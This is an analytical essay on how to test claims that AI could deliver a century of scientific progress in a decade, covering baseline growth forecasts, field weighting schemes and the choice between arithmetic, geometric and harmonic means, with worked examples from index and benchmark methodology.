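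Economists usually assume that total factor productivity follows a compound path, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, but the evidence for this assumption is weaker than its popularity suggests. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, fitted a compound path and a straight line to American data from 1947 to 1983 and used both to forecast 1984 to 2019. The compound forecast was too high, while the straight-line forecast was close. Since the Second World War, American productivity has gained about 2.5% of its 1947 level every year. Because the annual gain stayed the same while the level rose, the growth rate fell from 2.5% to around 1% after 60 years. In a sample of 23 countries, the compound model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, also doubted compound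 growth after comparing the two models on output per person in 18 mature economies.

The table shows how much this matters, assuming that productivity now gains 1.25% of today's level a year under both forecasts.

| Rise in productivity over the decade | Baseline years if growth compounds | Baseline years if yearly gains stay equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.71-fold | 43 | 57 |
| 2.25-fold | 65 | 100 |
| 3.49-fold | 100 | 199 |
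| 50-fold | 313 | 3,920 |

If productivity rose 2.25-fold in a decade, that would exactly match a century of progress on the straight-line forecast but fall well short of it on the compound forecast. For the conservative scenario in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the straight line gives almost four thousand years of progress instead of three hundred. The paper's growth model implies compound growth, so MacAskill and Moorhouse couldn't adopt the straight line without changing the model. But a critic who prefers the straight line should find their claim easier to meet.

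Neither forecast is reliable over a hundred years. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon tested mainly ten-year forecasts, and they acknowledge that their data can't rule out weaker forms of compounding. Both of their models also failed to predict the 1930s, when yearly gains in American productivity became much larger. *Additive Growth*, an earlier paper on the same idea, finds similar jumps in the late 1600s and early 1800s. A baseline path for the next century would have to include a guess about whether another such jump would have come without AI.

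### Fields with no natural unit

Economists who study progress choose fields that have a natural unit. According to the OECD, Bloom and colleagues used crop yields for agriculture and years of life saved for health. Mathematics has no such unit. A count of theorems depends on how mathematicians divide their work, since they can state the same result as one theorem or as five.

Productivity could serve as a common unit for every field. Cowen and Southwood give one reason to use it, which is that an idea matters partly because people use it. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine of 1485 changed almost nothing, while a heavier plough fed many people in northern Europe. But productivity misses most of what pure science is for. The science writer Philip Ball points out that the evidence for the Big Bang and the discoveries of dark energy and the Higgs boson hardly affected economic growth. Most mathematics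 would also count for nothing until someone applied it, perhaps a century later.

Citations are another possible measure of progress. Michael Park and colleagues used the pattern of later citations to measure how "disruptive" 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were, and found a steep fall since the 1950s. *Nature* published their paper in 2023 and later published another that disputes the finding, as The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports. Researchers can't yet use the measure to compare an AI-assisted decade with earlier ones while they disagree about whether it has been falling for seventy years.

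The remaining option is to ask experts. In 2018, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen published a survey in *The Atlantic* in which scientists compared pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field. A physicist might judge whether the discovery of the neutron or of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, contributed more to scientific understanding. According to a passage quoted on the blog Nanopolitan (2018), they asked 93 physicists from leading departments to judge 1,370 pairs, and they dated each discovery by when it was made, not when it won the prize. They scored each decade by the probability that a discovery from that decade would beat one from another decade.

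Physicists rated the 1910s and 1920s highest. In chemistry and in medicine, the second half of the century rated higher than the first. The survey stops at the end of the 1980s because, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by 2018. A similar survey at the end of an AI-assisted decade would have hardly any prizes for that decade's discoveries.

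The survey gives a defensible ranking of decades within a field. It doesn't measure the distances between them, because judges say which discovery is more important but not by how much. If every physicist prefers the neutron, it wins all its comparisons whether they think it slightly more important or ten times more important. The statistical models behind chess ratings can turn win rates into distances, but only by assuming that judges disagree less when the gap is bigger. The distances would then depend on how much scientists agree, which may differ between fields.

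The scores also can't be used to compare fields. Physicists compared discoveries in physics only with other discoveries in physics, so a field's decades always average a score of about 50%, however much the field progressed. The scores also describe the typical prize-winning discovery, not the total amount of progress. The physics committee awards one prize a year however much physicists discover, so a decade with ten times as many great discoveries would still have only about ten prizes, and its score would rise only to the extent that those ten were better than usual.

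Mathematicians could instead say how many years of mathematics immediately before the AI-assisted decade were worth as much as that decade. Their answer would come closer to measuring an amount of progress. If they answered a hundred, the decade would have matched the previous century's absolute gain. This is the easiest of the three tests above to pass. If the value of mathematics grew like productivity, by 1.25% a year, mathematicians would report a century's worth of progress after only 43 baseline years.

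Counting baseline years directly would mean estimating when mathematicians would have reached the same point without AI. For a small speed-up, experts could list open problems in advance and estimate when people would solve each one. These estimates would be rough, since forecasts can depend heavily on how the questions are worded, as they did in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. For the speed-up of 60 in the five-field example, the experts would have to forecast mathematics without AI six hundred years ahead.

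## Choosing the fields and their weights

Once each field has a speed-up, an index needs a list of fields and a weight for each. In the five-field example, equal weights give an index of 20.7, but that figure depends on how the list divides up science, even when the science itself is the same. Listing pure and applied mathematics as separate fields, each with a speed-up of 60, gives mathematics two of six equal shares and raises the index to 27.3. Dividing biomedicine instead into genetics, neuroscience, pharmacology and clinical medicine, each with a speed-up of 4, lowers the index to 14.4. With ten biomedical fields it would be just under 10, and the decade would no longer count as a century of progress.

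### Drawing up the list

Official statistics divide science in more than one way. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, publishes one table of university research spending by field and another of scientific papers by field. Seven rows of the spending table match the example: mathematics, computer science, chemistry, materials science, biological sciences, health sciences and physics. If each row takes the speed-up of its field in the example, equal weights give an index of 16.5. The table of papers has the same rows except mathematics, which it includes under "Other". Equal weights on the remaining six give 9.25, so whether the claim counts as met depends on which of the two tables is used.

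The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide to building indices, warns that giving every variable the same weight gives more total weight to groups with more variables. The remedy is to weight the broad groups before dividing them. If biomedicine gets one-fifth and its four branches share that fifth, the index stays at 20.7. Weights based on spending or papers avoid the problem automatically, because dividing a field also divides its budget and its publications.

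Overlap between fields is harder to handle. The OECD gives the example of an index of firms' readiness for electronic business, which included both the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website. The two had a correlation of 0.88, so one could argue that the index counted the same thing twice. Including both mathematics and theoretical computer science could also count the same thing twice, since AI would probably speed up both for the same reason. The OECD advises against settling such cases by correlation alone. Two fields that speed up together may still produce different knowledge, in which case each should have its own weight.

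Leaving a field out gives it a weight of zero, as Decancq and Lugo (2010) point out in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, a survey of eight ways to set weights. The five-field example leaves out engineering, which receives 16% of American university research spending and produces 17% of the world's scientific papers. It also leaves out the social sciences, even though MacAskill and Moorhouse count new theories of political justice as progress.

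### Equal weights

An equal-weight index measures how the average field on the list did. The best argument for it is that nobody has a better-supported alternative and anyone can check the arithmetic. But equal weighting is still a choice, and it can imply trade-offs that the index's designers never intended.

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations uses to compare countries, is the best-known example. For years it gave equal weight to health, education and income, and it measured income on a logarithmic scale. Decancq and Lugo calculate that, as a result, an extra year of life expectancy counted as much as nearly $7,000 of extra income per person in Belgium, but about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. The HDI's designers chose equal weights because they considered the three dimensions equally important, but few people would defend these valuations.

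In the five-field example, equal weights mean that one baseline year of mathematics is worth one baseline year of biomedicine. Someone who values a year's worth of new medicines more than a year's worth of new theorems should reject equal weights. But equal weights can still be defensible. Shyamal Chowdhury and Lyn Squire called them "universally considered to be wrong", then asked development researchers around the world to weight the parts of the HDI. On average, the researchers' weights were not statistically different from equal weights.

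### Spending, researchers and papers

Other weights are based on what a field uses or produces. NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by FY 2023 total, source of funds* gives spending at American universities in the 2024 fiscal year. NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field* counts papers from 2023 in Scopus, a large publication database. The table below converts both into weights and omits mathematics because the second source does not list it separately. Biomedicine combines the biological and health sciences, and physics includes theoretical work. The last row applies the example's speed-ups.

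| Field | US university spending | US papers | World papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 5.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Materials and chemistry | 4.1% | 6.0% | 13.3% |
| Biomedicine | 85.7% | 73.0% | 54.6% |
| Physics | 4.5% | 7.4% | 11.9% |
| Index for the four fields | 5.5 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

Computer science's share of the world's papers is three and a half times its share of American university spending. Part of the gap comes from comparing one country with the world, but even within the United States, computer science's share of papers is more than twice its share of spending. Weighting the fields by Chinese papers would give an index of 10.5, and weighting them by Indian papers would give 14.6, because computer science makes up a larger share of papers in those countries.

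Spending shares show where a society puts its research money. The best argument for using them is that people who set budgets have to give up one thing to fund another. But those people are a particular group, since the US federal government paid for 58% of the research in the table. Spending also measures cost, and a dollar may produce much more benefit in one field than in another. Mathematics receives only 1.7% of the spending across the five fields, partly because mathematicians need little equipment.

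Research that needs little equipment is cheap, and AI should also speed it up most, so spending weights will tend to be smallest where speed-ups are largest. Adding mathematics to the spending column raises the index only to 6.4, well short of 10. The table covers only universities, though, and a wider count could change this result a good deal. Company laboratories do much of the research on drugs and software, and including them could raise the weight of biomedicine, which has a speed-up of 4, or of computer science, which has a speed-up of 30.

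Weights based on the number of researchers reflect which fields scientists work in, and they avoid counting a field as important because its machines are expensive. American universities spend about 51 times as much on biomedicine as on mathematics. If supporting a biomedical researcher cost four times as much as supporting a mathematician (an invented figure), there would be only about 13 times as many biomedical researchers as mathematicians. The weights depend on whether they include technicians, graduate students and doctors who enrol patients in trials. Headcounts also become a poorer guide as AI systems take over research, since a field could then have few people but a lot of research effort.

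Paper counts measure where published results come from. Their main advantage is coverage, since Scopus allows the same count for every country and year. However, a paper may represent a month of work in one field and a decade in another. NCSES includes conference papers, excludes preprints, and counts only papers with English titles and abstracts. Filtering out low-quality publications changes the count by 21% in materials science but by less than 1% in astronomy, according to NCSES's *Technical Appendix*. The mix of fields also depends on which countries the papers come from. Chinese authors accounted for 51% of the growth in papers between 2014 and 2023, and they publish more in engineering than in any other field.

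AI could distort paper counts further. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. If the weights came from papers written during the decade, a field that adopted AI quickly could therefore receive a larger weight as well as progress faster.

When fields are weighted by their number of papers, a small field can also determine whether the index reaches 10. In the world column, the index without mathematics is 9.5. Adding mathematics would raise it to 10 if the field produced about 0.65% of the world's papers, because each mathematics paper would carry a speed-up of 60. For American papers, mathematics would need a share of about 3.2%.

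### Economic value and human benefit

Spending, researchers and papers stand in for something harder to measure, which is how much a field's progress is worth. If that were known, the weights would follow from it. Let v₁ be the value of one baseline year of the first field, v₂ the value of one baseline year of the second, and so on. Then

value of a sped-up year / value of an ordinary year = (v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … + vₙsₙ) / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

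This is the ordinary weighted index, with each field's weight equal to its share of the value of a year without AI. With these weights, an index of 10 means that each calendar year brought ten times as much value as it would have without AI. The formula assumes that the sixtieth baseline year of progress in mathematics is worth as much as the first. That assumption is doubtful, and a different kind of average can relax it.

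A field's weight measures the value of a year's progress in it, which can differ greatly from the value of the field as a whole. Physics underlies most of modern technology, but if it would have advanced very little in an ordinary year, a baseline year of physics is worth little, and its past achievements don't justify a large weight.

A field's economic value is what people would pay for its progress. Economists have estimated prices for some things that nobody buys directly. Decancq and Lugo cite work by Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel on the value of health and longevity, and many studies of how much schooling raises earnings. An economist could take the yearly rise in record life expectancy, which has been a quarter of a year, decide how much of it to credit to biomedicine, and multiply by the price people put on a year of life. This method has the advantage of stating the trade-offs in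 money, a familiar unit.

Prices reflect how much money people have, so weighting fields by price would count a disease of rich people for more than an equally harmful disease of poor people. James Foster and Amartya Sen, whom Decancq and Lugo quote, consider prices generally inappropriate for comparing well-being. Price weights would also give most mathematics almost no value, as productivity weights did.

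Weighting fields by human benefit means judging a year's progress by how much it improves people's lives, whether or not they could pay for it. Most people probably care about compression claims for this reason, since a century of medicine in a decade would matter to them in a way that a century of topology would not. Well-being researchers can estimate such benefits in two ways. They can ask people directly, as Hans de Kruijk and Martine Rutten did using a survey in which Maldivian households ranked the components of a good standard of living. They can also compare people's reported life satisfaction with their health, income and employment, and use the strength of each relationship as a weight.

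Both methods work better for health than for science. Few survey respondents could say what a year of progress in chemistry does for them, and no survey of life satisfaction records how much someone has benefited from mathematics. *Composite indices and preference-based measures of wellbeing*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that methods based on people's own trade-offs need a lot of data.

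Weighting fields by human benefit can also count the same benefit twice. If a new statistical method shortens drug trials, for example, the resulting drugs are progress in biomedicine and the method is progress in mathematics. Crediting both fields with the full benefit would overstate the total. Crediting only biomedicine would leave mathematics with almost no weight, even though biomedicine needed it.

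### Asking experts

When there isn't enough data to set the weights, an index maker can ask people who know the fields. In the usual method, budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the items. Massimiliano Mascherini and Bryony Hoskins used it with 27 experts for an index of active citizenship, then took the median number of points for each item. In a German study of air pollution indicators, 400 experts from very different backgrounds gave consistent answers. The OECD recommends at most 10 to 12 items because longer lists are too demanding for the experts, so an index of scientific progress would have to use broad fields.

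Experts can draw on knowledge that no database contains, such as whether a field's recent papers matter. But their answers depend on who is on the panel, and mathematicians may value mathematics more than patients do. Experts also usually think of points as measures of importance, while in a weighted average the points determine how much progress in one field makes up for less in another. An expert who gives biomedicine 50 points and mathematics 2 may mean only that medicine matters far more, but the index will count 25 baseline years of mathematics as equal to one of biomedicine. It would be better to ask experts how many years of ordinary progress in mathematics they would give up for one more year of ordinary progress in medicine.

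Suppose a panel that cares mainly about human benefit assigns weights of 2% to mathematics, 18% to computer science, 20% to materials and chemistry, 50% to biomedicine and 10% to experimental physics. These weights are invented, like the speed-ups.

| Field | Weight | Speed-up | Points added to the index | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2% | 60 | 1.20 | 11.6% |
| Computer science | 18% | 30 | 5.40 | 52.2% |
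| Materials and chemistry | 20% | 8 | 1.60 | 15.5% |
| Biomedicine | 50% | 4 | 2.00 | 19.3% |
| Experimental physics | 10% | 1.5 | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 10.35 | 100% |

The index is 10.35, so the decade barely passes. Moving 1.4 points of weight from computer science to biomedicine lowers the index to 9.99, and the decade fails. No panel could defend its weights to that precision, since an expert who gives computer science 18 points could as easily have given it 15 or 20.

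### Weight and influence

The panel gave half of the weight to biomedicine, but more than half of the index comes from computer science. Such mismatches between weight and influence are common in indices of all kinds. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, compared the weights of the variables in six well-known indices with their influence. They defined a variable's influence as the expected fraction by which the index's variance would fall if that variable were held constant.

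Equal weights don't necessarily give scores equal influence. For example, a university dean might give equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores differ much more between staff than the other two (a variance of 7 instead of 1), publications account for 78% of the variation in the final score, and teaching and administration for 11% each. The dean could rescale all three to have the same variance. But if staff who teach well also tend to do more administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching and administration will each have almost three times as much influence as publications.

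In real indices too, a measure's weight can differ from its influence. The four measures in the 2009 version of the HDI had weights ranging from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for life expectancy and for income. Since countries that do well on one measure usually do well on the others, all four had about the same influence. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five parts a weight of two-sevenths each, but holding one constant would have cut the variation between countries by 67%, and holding the other constant by only 9%.

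Adjusting the weights doesn't always solve the problem. For the Sustainable Society Index, equal influence would have required weights of 16% and 41% for those two parts, but for four other indices, Paruolo and colleagues found that no set of positive weights would produce the intended influence.

These measures describe differences between countries or universities, whereas an index of scientific progress may cover a single decade. The same mathematics still applies to uncertainty about the speed-ups. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in a field's estimated speed-up, and the errors are independent, the field's share of the uncertainty (variance) in the index is

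wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

If every speed-up is uncertain by the same percentage, computer science accounts for 78% of the uncertainty in the index under the panel's weights, and biomedicine for 11%. Estimates for fast fields are probably less certain even in percentage terms, as Amdahl's law implies, which would widen the gap. Errors may also be correlated, as the dean's scores were. Someone who overestimates how well AI reasons will probably overestimate the speed-ups of both mathematics and computer science.

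The panel may therefore spend weeks debating the weight of biomedicine, although the result depends at least as much on the estimated speed-up in computer science. If that estimate were 28 instead of 30, the index would be 9.99 and the decade would fail, even with the same weights.

### Defending a set of weights

Some analysts try to avoid arguing over weights by calculating them from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, gives more weight to variables that move together. But an index of scientific progress would have few observations to apply it to, and fields that move together are not necessarily more valuable. Decancq and Lugo's more basic objection, which they trace to the philosopher David Hume, is that facts about how things are can't by themselves show how much each ought to count. The OECD handbook similarly calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever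 method produced them.

Another approach, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country in a comparison the weights that make it look best, which protects countries from being judged by someone else's priorities. Without limits on the weights, this approach would be useless for a compression claim, because a supporter could report an index of 60 by putting all the weight on mathematics, and a critic could report 1.5 by putting it all on experimental physics.

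An earlier version of the survey by Decancq and Lugo proposes three tests for weights. They should be explicit enough for the public to examine, they should take account of the trade-offs they create, and they should respect people's own preferences. The trade-offs are easy to state for the five-field example. The index reaches 10 when

50m + 20c ≥ 2k + 6b + 8.5p

where m, c, k, b and p are the weights of mathematics, computer science, materials and chemistry, biomedicine, and experimental physics. Each number is the distance between that field's speed-up and 10. One point of weight on mathematics offsets more than eight points on biomedicine, so people who disagree about the result should look first at how much weight each of them gives to mathematics.

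Decancq and Lugo also suggest using a range of acceptable weights when people can't agree on one set, though some comparisons will then have no answer. They cite a study by Richard Becker and colleagues of 329 American metropolitan areas, in which 59 areas could rank either first or last for quality of life, depending on the weights. In the five-field example, suppose the panel agrees on every weight except those for computer science and biomedicine, which together total 68%. If some members want 10% for computer science and others 25%, the index runs from 8.3 to 12.2. The panel could then say that the decade brought between 83 and 122 baseline years of progress, but not whether it brought at least 100.

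## Averaging the speed-ups: arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

Every index so far has multiplied each field's speed-up by its weight and added the results, which makes it an arithmetic mean. Two other averages are in common use, and both can take the same weights:

arithmetic mean = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

geometric mean = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

harmonic mean = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

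With equal weights, the geometric mean of the five speed-ups is the fifth root of their product. The product is 60 × 30 × 8 × 4 × 1.5 = 86,400, and its fifth root is 9.7. The five reciprocals (1/60, 1/30 and so on) average 0.218, so the harmonic mean is 1 divided by 0.218, or 4.6.

The table compares these results with two simpler rules, the median and the minimum. It also shows the result of every rule under the invented expert panel's weights, which give biomedicine half of the total. With those weights, the median is the speed-up that has half the weight on either side.

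| Rule | Equal weights | Panel's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 20.7 | 10.35 |
| Geometric mean | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Median | 8 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Minimum | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only the arithmetic mean reaches 10. The three means agree when every field has the same speed-up. Otherwise the arithmetic mean is the highest and the harmonic mean the lowest, and the gaps widen as the speed-ups diverge.

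### What each average measures

"A century in a decade" can mean that ten years bring a hundred years' worth of progress, or that a hundred years' worth of progress takes ten years. These are equivalent for a single field but not for several fields with different speed-ups, because the first meaning fixes the time and the second fixes the amount of progress.

The arithmetic mean averages the fields' progress for a fixed period. Over the decade, the five fields together make 1,035 baseline years of progress, an average of 207 per field, which is a speed-up of 20.7.

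The harmonic mean gives the overall speed-up when the amount of work in each field is fixed. Suppose a research programme would take 100 years at the ordinary pace, 20 in each field, and the fields do their parts one after another. With the speed-ups, mathematics takes four months, computer science eight months, materials and chemistry two and a half years, biomedicine five years, and experimental physics more than thirteen. The whole programme takes 21.8 years, compared with the roughly 10 years implied by the geometric mean, so the overall speed-up is 4.6 times.

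Real fields work in parallel. If all five started their 20 baseline years of work at once, the programme would end when experimental physics finished, after 13.3 years instead of 20. The speed-up would be 1.5, the lowest of the five. The harmonic mean fits cases where the same people or money move from one job to the next, or where one job has to wait for another. The minimum fits the literal reading of the claim, in which every field has to complete its century, because the last field finishes after 67 years.

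The geometric mean describes the typical proportional speed-up. If every field had this speed-up, the product of the speed-ups would be the same. The geometric mean does not measure an amount of progress or a length of time. Taking it is equivalent to averaging the speed-ups on a logarithmic scale. In powers of ten, the speed-up is 1.78 in mathematics and 0.18 in experimental physics, and the five fields average 0.987, just short of the 1 needed for a tenfold speed-up. Raising any one field's speed-up by 16% would make up the difference, whether mathematics went from 60 to 69.4 or experimental physics from 1.5 to 1.74.

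This makes the choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale matter across fields, whereas within a field it didn't change the number of baseline years. Going from 30 to 60 counts the same as going from 1.5 to 3 on a logarithmic scale, because both are doublings, but twenty times as much on a linear scale.

A separate reason to use the geometric mean is easily confused with this one. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, distinguishes averages that estimate a single unknown value from averages that serve as scores for comparing sets of numbers. For estimates, the right mean depends on how the errors are distributed, and the geometric mean suits errors that are as likely to double the value as to halve it. If three forecasters put the speed-up in mathematics at 33, 60 and 100, it would be reasonable to take the geometric mean, 58, as the best single estimate. This does not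 justify using the geometric mean to combine mathematics with biomedicine, because their speed-ups are not estimates of the same thing.

### How far one fast field can carry the index

Suppose there are only two fields. One speeds up 100-fold and the other doesn't change at all. The index reaches 10 when the fast field has

- 9% of the weight, with the arithmetic mean
- 50% of the weight, with the geometric mean
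- 91% of the weight, with the harmonic mean

The effect of a disagreement about weights therefore depends on which mean is used. A critic who accepts the arithmetic mean has to argue that the fast field deserves less than a tenth of the total weight, which is hard to defend for a field like computer science. Under the harmonic mean, a supporter has to argue that the fast field makes up nearly all of science.

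At equal weights, the three means for this pair are 50.5, 10 and just under 2. If the fast field kept accelerating, the arithmetic mean would rise linearly with its speed-up and the geometric mean with the square root, but the harmonic mean would never pass 2. In the five-field example, the harmonic mean can't pass 7.5 at equal weights while experimental physics stays at 1.5, even if the other four fields became infinitely fast. Amdahl's law puts the same kind of limit on a single field, and Nematallah shows that the law is a special case of the weighted harmonic mean.

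The rules also differ in how sensitive they are to bad estimates. If the uncertain speed-up in mathematics goes from 33 to 100, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles, while the geometric mean rises from 8.6 to 10.8, crossing the threshold. The harmonic mean rises only from 4.52 to 4.61 because it depends mostly on the slow fields, whose speed-ups are easier to estimate. This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't justify using the harmonic mean to measure how much progress the decade brought.

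### Reversing the comparison

The arithmetic mean of speed-ups can make each of two periods look faster than the other. Suppose one field goes ten times faster during the AI-assisted decade and another goes ten times slower, perhaps because its researchers move to the first. The ratios of the new pace to the old are 10 and 0.1, and their arithmetic mean is 5.05, so the new period appears about five times as fast as the old. Dividing the old pace by the new gives ratios of 0.1 and 10, which have the same mean, so the old period appears about five times as fast as the new. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

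The same thing happens less visibly in the five-field example. The AI-assisted pace is on average 20.7 times the ordinary pace, but the ordinary pace is on average 0.218 times the AI-assisted pace, which suggests a speed-up of only 4.6, again the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is 9.7 for the first comparison and 1/9.7 for the second, so both give the same speed-up.

*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of how fast different repairs to the same software run, uses the geometric mean for this reason. No repair had a better claim than the others to be the standard, so the result had to stay the same when the two sides of the comparison were swapped. A compression claim, however, has a reference, the baseline path, and nobody needs to measure ordinary science as a fraction of accelerated science.

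The contradiction also depends on using equal weights in both directions. Suppose instead that each field is weighted by its share of the value of a year's progress, and that the two fields start out producing one unit of value each. After the change they produce 10 and 0.1, so the total rises from 2 to 10.1, a factor of 5.05. The first field now accounts for about 99% of the value. With the new weights, the reversed ratios average 1/5.05, or about 0.198, so the two comparisons agree. The remaining difficulty is that the weights have to change with the period.

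### The dispute over computer benchmarks

Computer scientists have argued about these means for forty years. To compare two machines, they time both on a set of standard programs, called benchmarks, and summarize the difference in one number. In *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), Fleming and Wallace argued that taking the arithmetic mean of results that have been divided by a reference machine's results leads to mistaken conclusions, and that the geometric mean avoids them.

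In one of their examples, processor X runs two programs in 20 and 40 units of time, and processor Y runs them in 10 and 80. The programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Using the weighted arithmetic mean, Y takes 1.1 times as long as X when X is the reference, and X takes 1.4 times as long as Y when Y is the reference. Whichever processor is not the reference looks slower. The weighted geometric mean puts Y ahead by the same margin with either reference.

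Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, took up the same example and reached the opposite conclusion. He took the time a computer needs to finish a given amount of work as the final measure of its performance. Y's weighted time is 38 and X's is 28, so Y is slower by that standard, although the geometric mean ranks it first. He granted that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong". He advised adding up the times before dividing by a reference.

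He made the point with three computers, each running two programs of 100 million operations.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Time for program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean of speeds | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean of speeds | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean of speeds | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

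The speeds are in millions of operations per second. Computer 1 takes much longer than the others to finish, but its arithmetic mean is about ten times theirs because it runs one program very fast. Of the three means, only the harmonic mean follows total time. Smith noted that the choice of mean matters little when a computer runs all programs at similar speeds and enormously when the speeds are orders of magnitude apart. The fields in the five-field example differ by a factor of 40.

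The dispute over which mean to use was not settled. SPEC, which maintains a widely used set of benchmarks, uses the geometric mean. Its programs represent kinds of work, not a schedule to run from start to finish. On one server, one SPEC program takes 503 seconds and another takes 113, but Nematallah points out that the first is not 4.5 times as important. He concludes that the geometric mean is right whenever equal percentage changes matter equally. When absolute changes matter, the arithmetic mean is right if the measured quantity rises in proportion to the thing of interest, and the harmonic mean is right if it falls as that thing rises. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all three means for combining speed-ups of separate programs. It allows the geometric mean only for successive accelerations of the same program,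 where the factors multiply.

The choice of mean still affects published rankings. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much faster AI coding agents could make 32 programs run, most of them scientific applications. Its main score is the average share of running time saved, which ranks agents in the same order as the harmonic mean of the speed-ups. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first with 67.4%, and one using Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 59.4%. Opus was narrowly ahead by geometric mean, at 3.94 against 3.83. Sonnet sped up every program by at least a quarter. Opus got no credit on several, including three that its provider's safety system had stopped, and its larger gains elsewhere made up for this only under the geometric mean.

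Smith's argument is strong because it rests on a total that anyone can measure with a clock, and science has no such total. The closest equivalent is the total value of a year's progress, the quantity behind the value weights described earlier. Adding up value first and comparing afterwards, as Smith recommends, gives the *arithmetic* mean of the speed-ups. He reached the harmonic mean because he fixed the work and measured the time, whereas a claim about what a decade will bring fixes the time and measures the progress. His principle of adding before comparing still applies to science, but his formula applies only to claims about how long a fixed amount of progress will take.

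Nematallah's case for the geometric mean would instead require the value judgement that doubling the pace of experimental physics is worth as much as doubling the pace of mathematics, whatever their current speeds. That is a possible view, but few people who make compression claims have argued for it.

### Indices with arbitrary units

A more general argument for the geometric mean comes from environmental economics. Pollutants are measured in different units, and the choice between kilograms and tonnes shouldn't affect whether the environment appears to be improving. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example with Dutch data. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 thousand tonnes. The arithmetic mean falls from 258 to 255, so pollution appears to have eased. But phosphorus pollution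 can also be stated as the amount of nitrogen that would do the same damage, which is ten times as much. The arithmetic mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650, so pollution appears to have worsened. The geometric mean falls in both cases.

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, turned this into a general result. They call an index meaningful if the way it ranks situations doesn't depend on the choice of units. Their result for quantities like pollutant loads rests on these conditions:

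- Every quantity is positive and has a natural zero, so that changing its unit only multiplies it by a constant.
- Each quantity can change its unit independently of the others.
- Small changes in the data don't make the ranking jump.
- More of any one quantity, with the others unchanged, always moves the ranking in the same direction.

Under these conditions, the only meaningful index is a weighted geometric mean or something that ranks situations identically.

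Speed-ups meet all of these conditions except the second. They have a natural zero, which means no progress, but every field's speed-up is in the same unit, baseline years per calendar year. Switching to baseline months multiplies all five speed-ups by 12 and raises the threshold from 10 to 120. When quantities share a unit, the theory allows a much wider class of indices. Welsch reports that if the trade-off between two fields also doesn't depend on how the others are doing, the remaining indices form a family that includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, likewise find that comparing arithmetic means is meaningful when all the measurements lie on one scale with a natural zero. Ebert and Welsch's result is therefore a strong reason not to take the arithmetic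 mean of counts of theorems and medicines, but it doesn't rule out the arithmetic mean once both are in baseline years.

A defender of the geometric mean could reply that the fields' speed-ups aren't really in the same unit, because each field's baseline year comes from its own forecast. If one forecast is wrong by a constant factor, only that field's speed-up changes. This gives the geometric mean a real advantage for comparing two decades, since the error multiplies both decades' means by the same factor and can't reverse their order.

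This advantage disappears when the geometric mean is compared with a fixed number. Suppose the baseline pace of biomedicine was two-thirds of what had been assumed, as in the earlier example of life expectancy rising by two months a year instead of three. The speed-up in biomedicine would then be 6 instead of 4. The geometric mean would rise from 9.7 to 10.5, and a decade that had failed the test would pass it.

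### The Human Development Index after 2010

The Human Development Index switched from one mean to another in 2010. Its scores for life expectancy, schooling and income each run from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the two versions:

before 2010: HDI = (life + schooling + income) / 3

since 2010: HDI = (life × schooling × income)^(1/3)

The United Nations made the change to reduce substitutability, as Urzúa and Vilbert (2024) explain in *An Oddity in the Human Development Index*. Under the old formula, a country could make up for any shortfall in health with a large enough gain in income, at a constant rate. Under the new one, each further gain in a strong area counts for less. The geometric mean thus penalises uneven results, one of the reasons Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019) list in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*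 for the wider move towards it.

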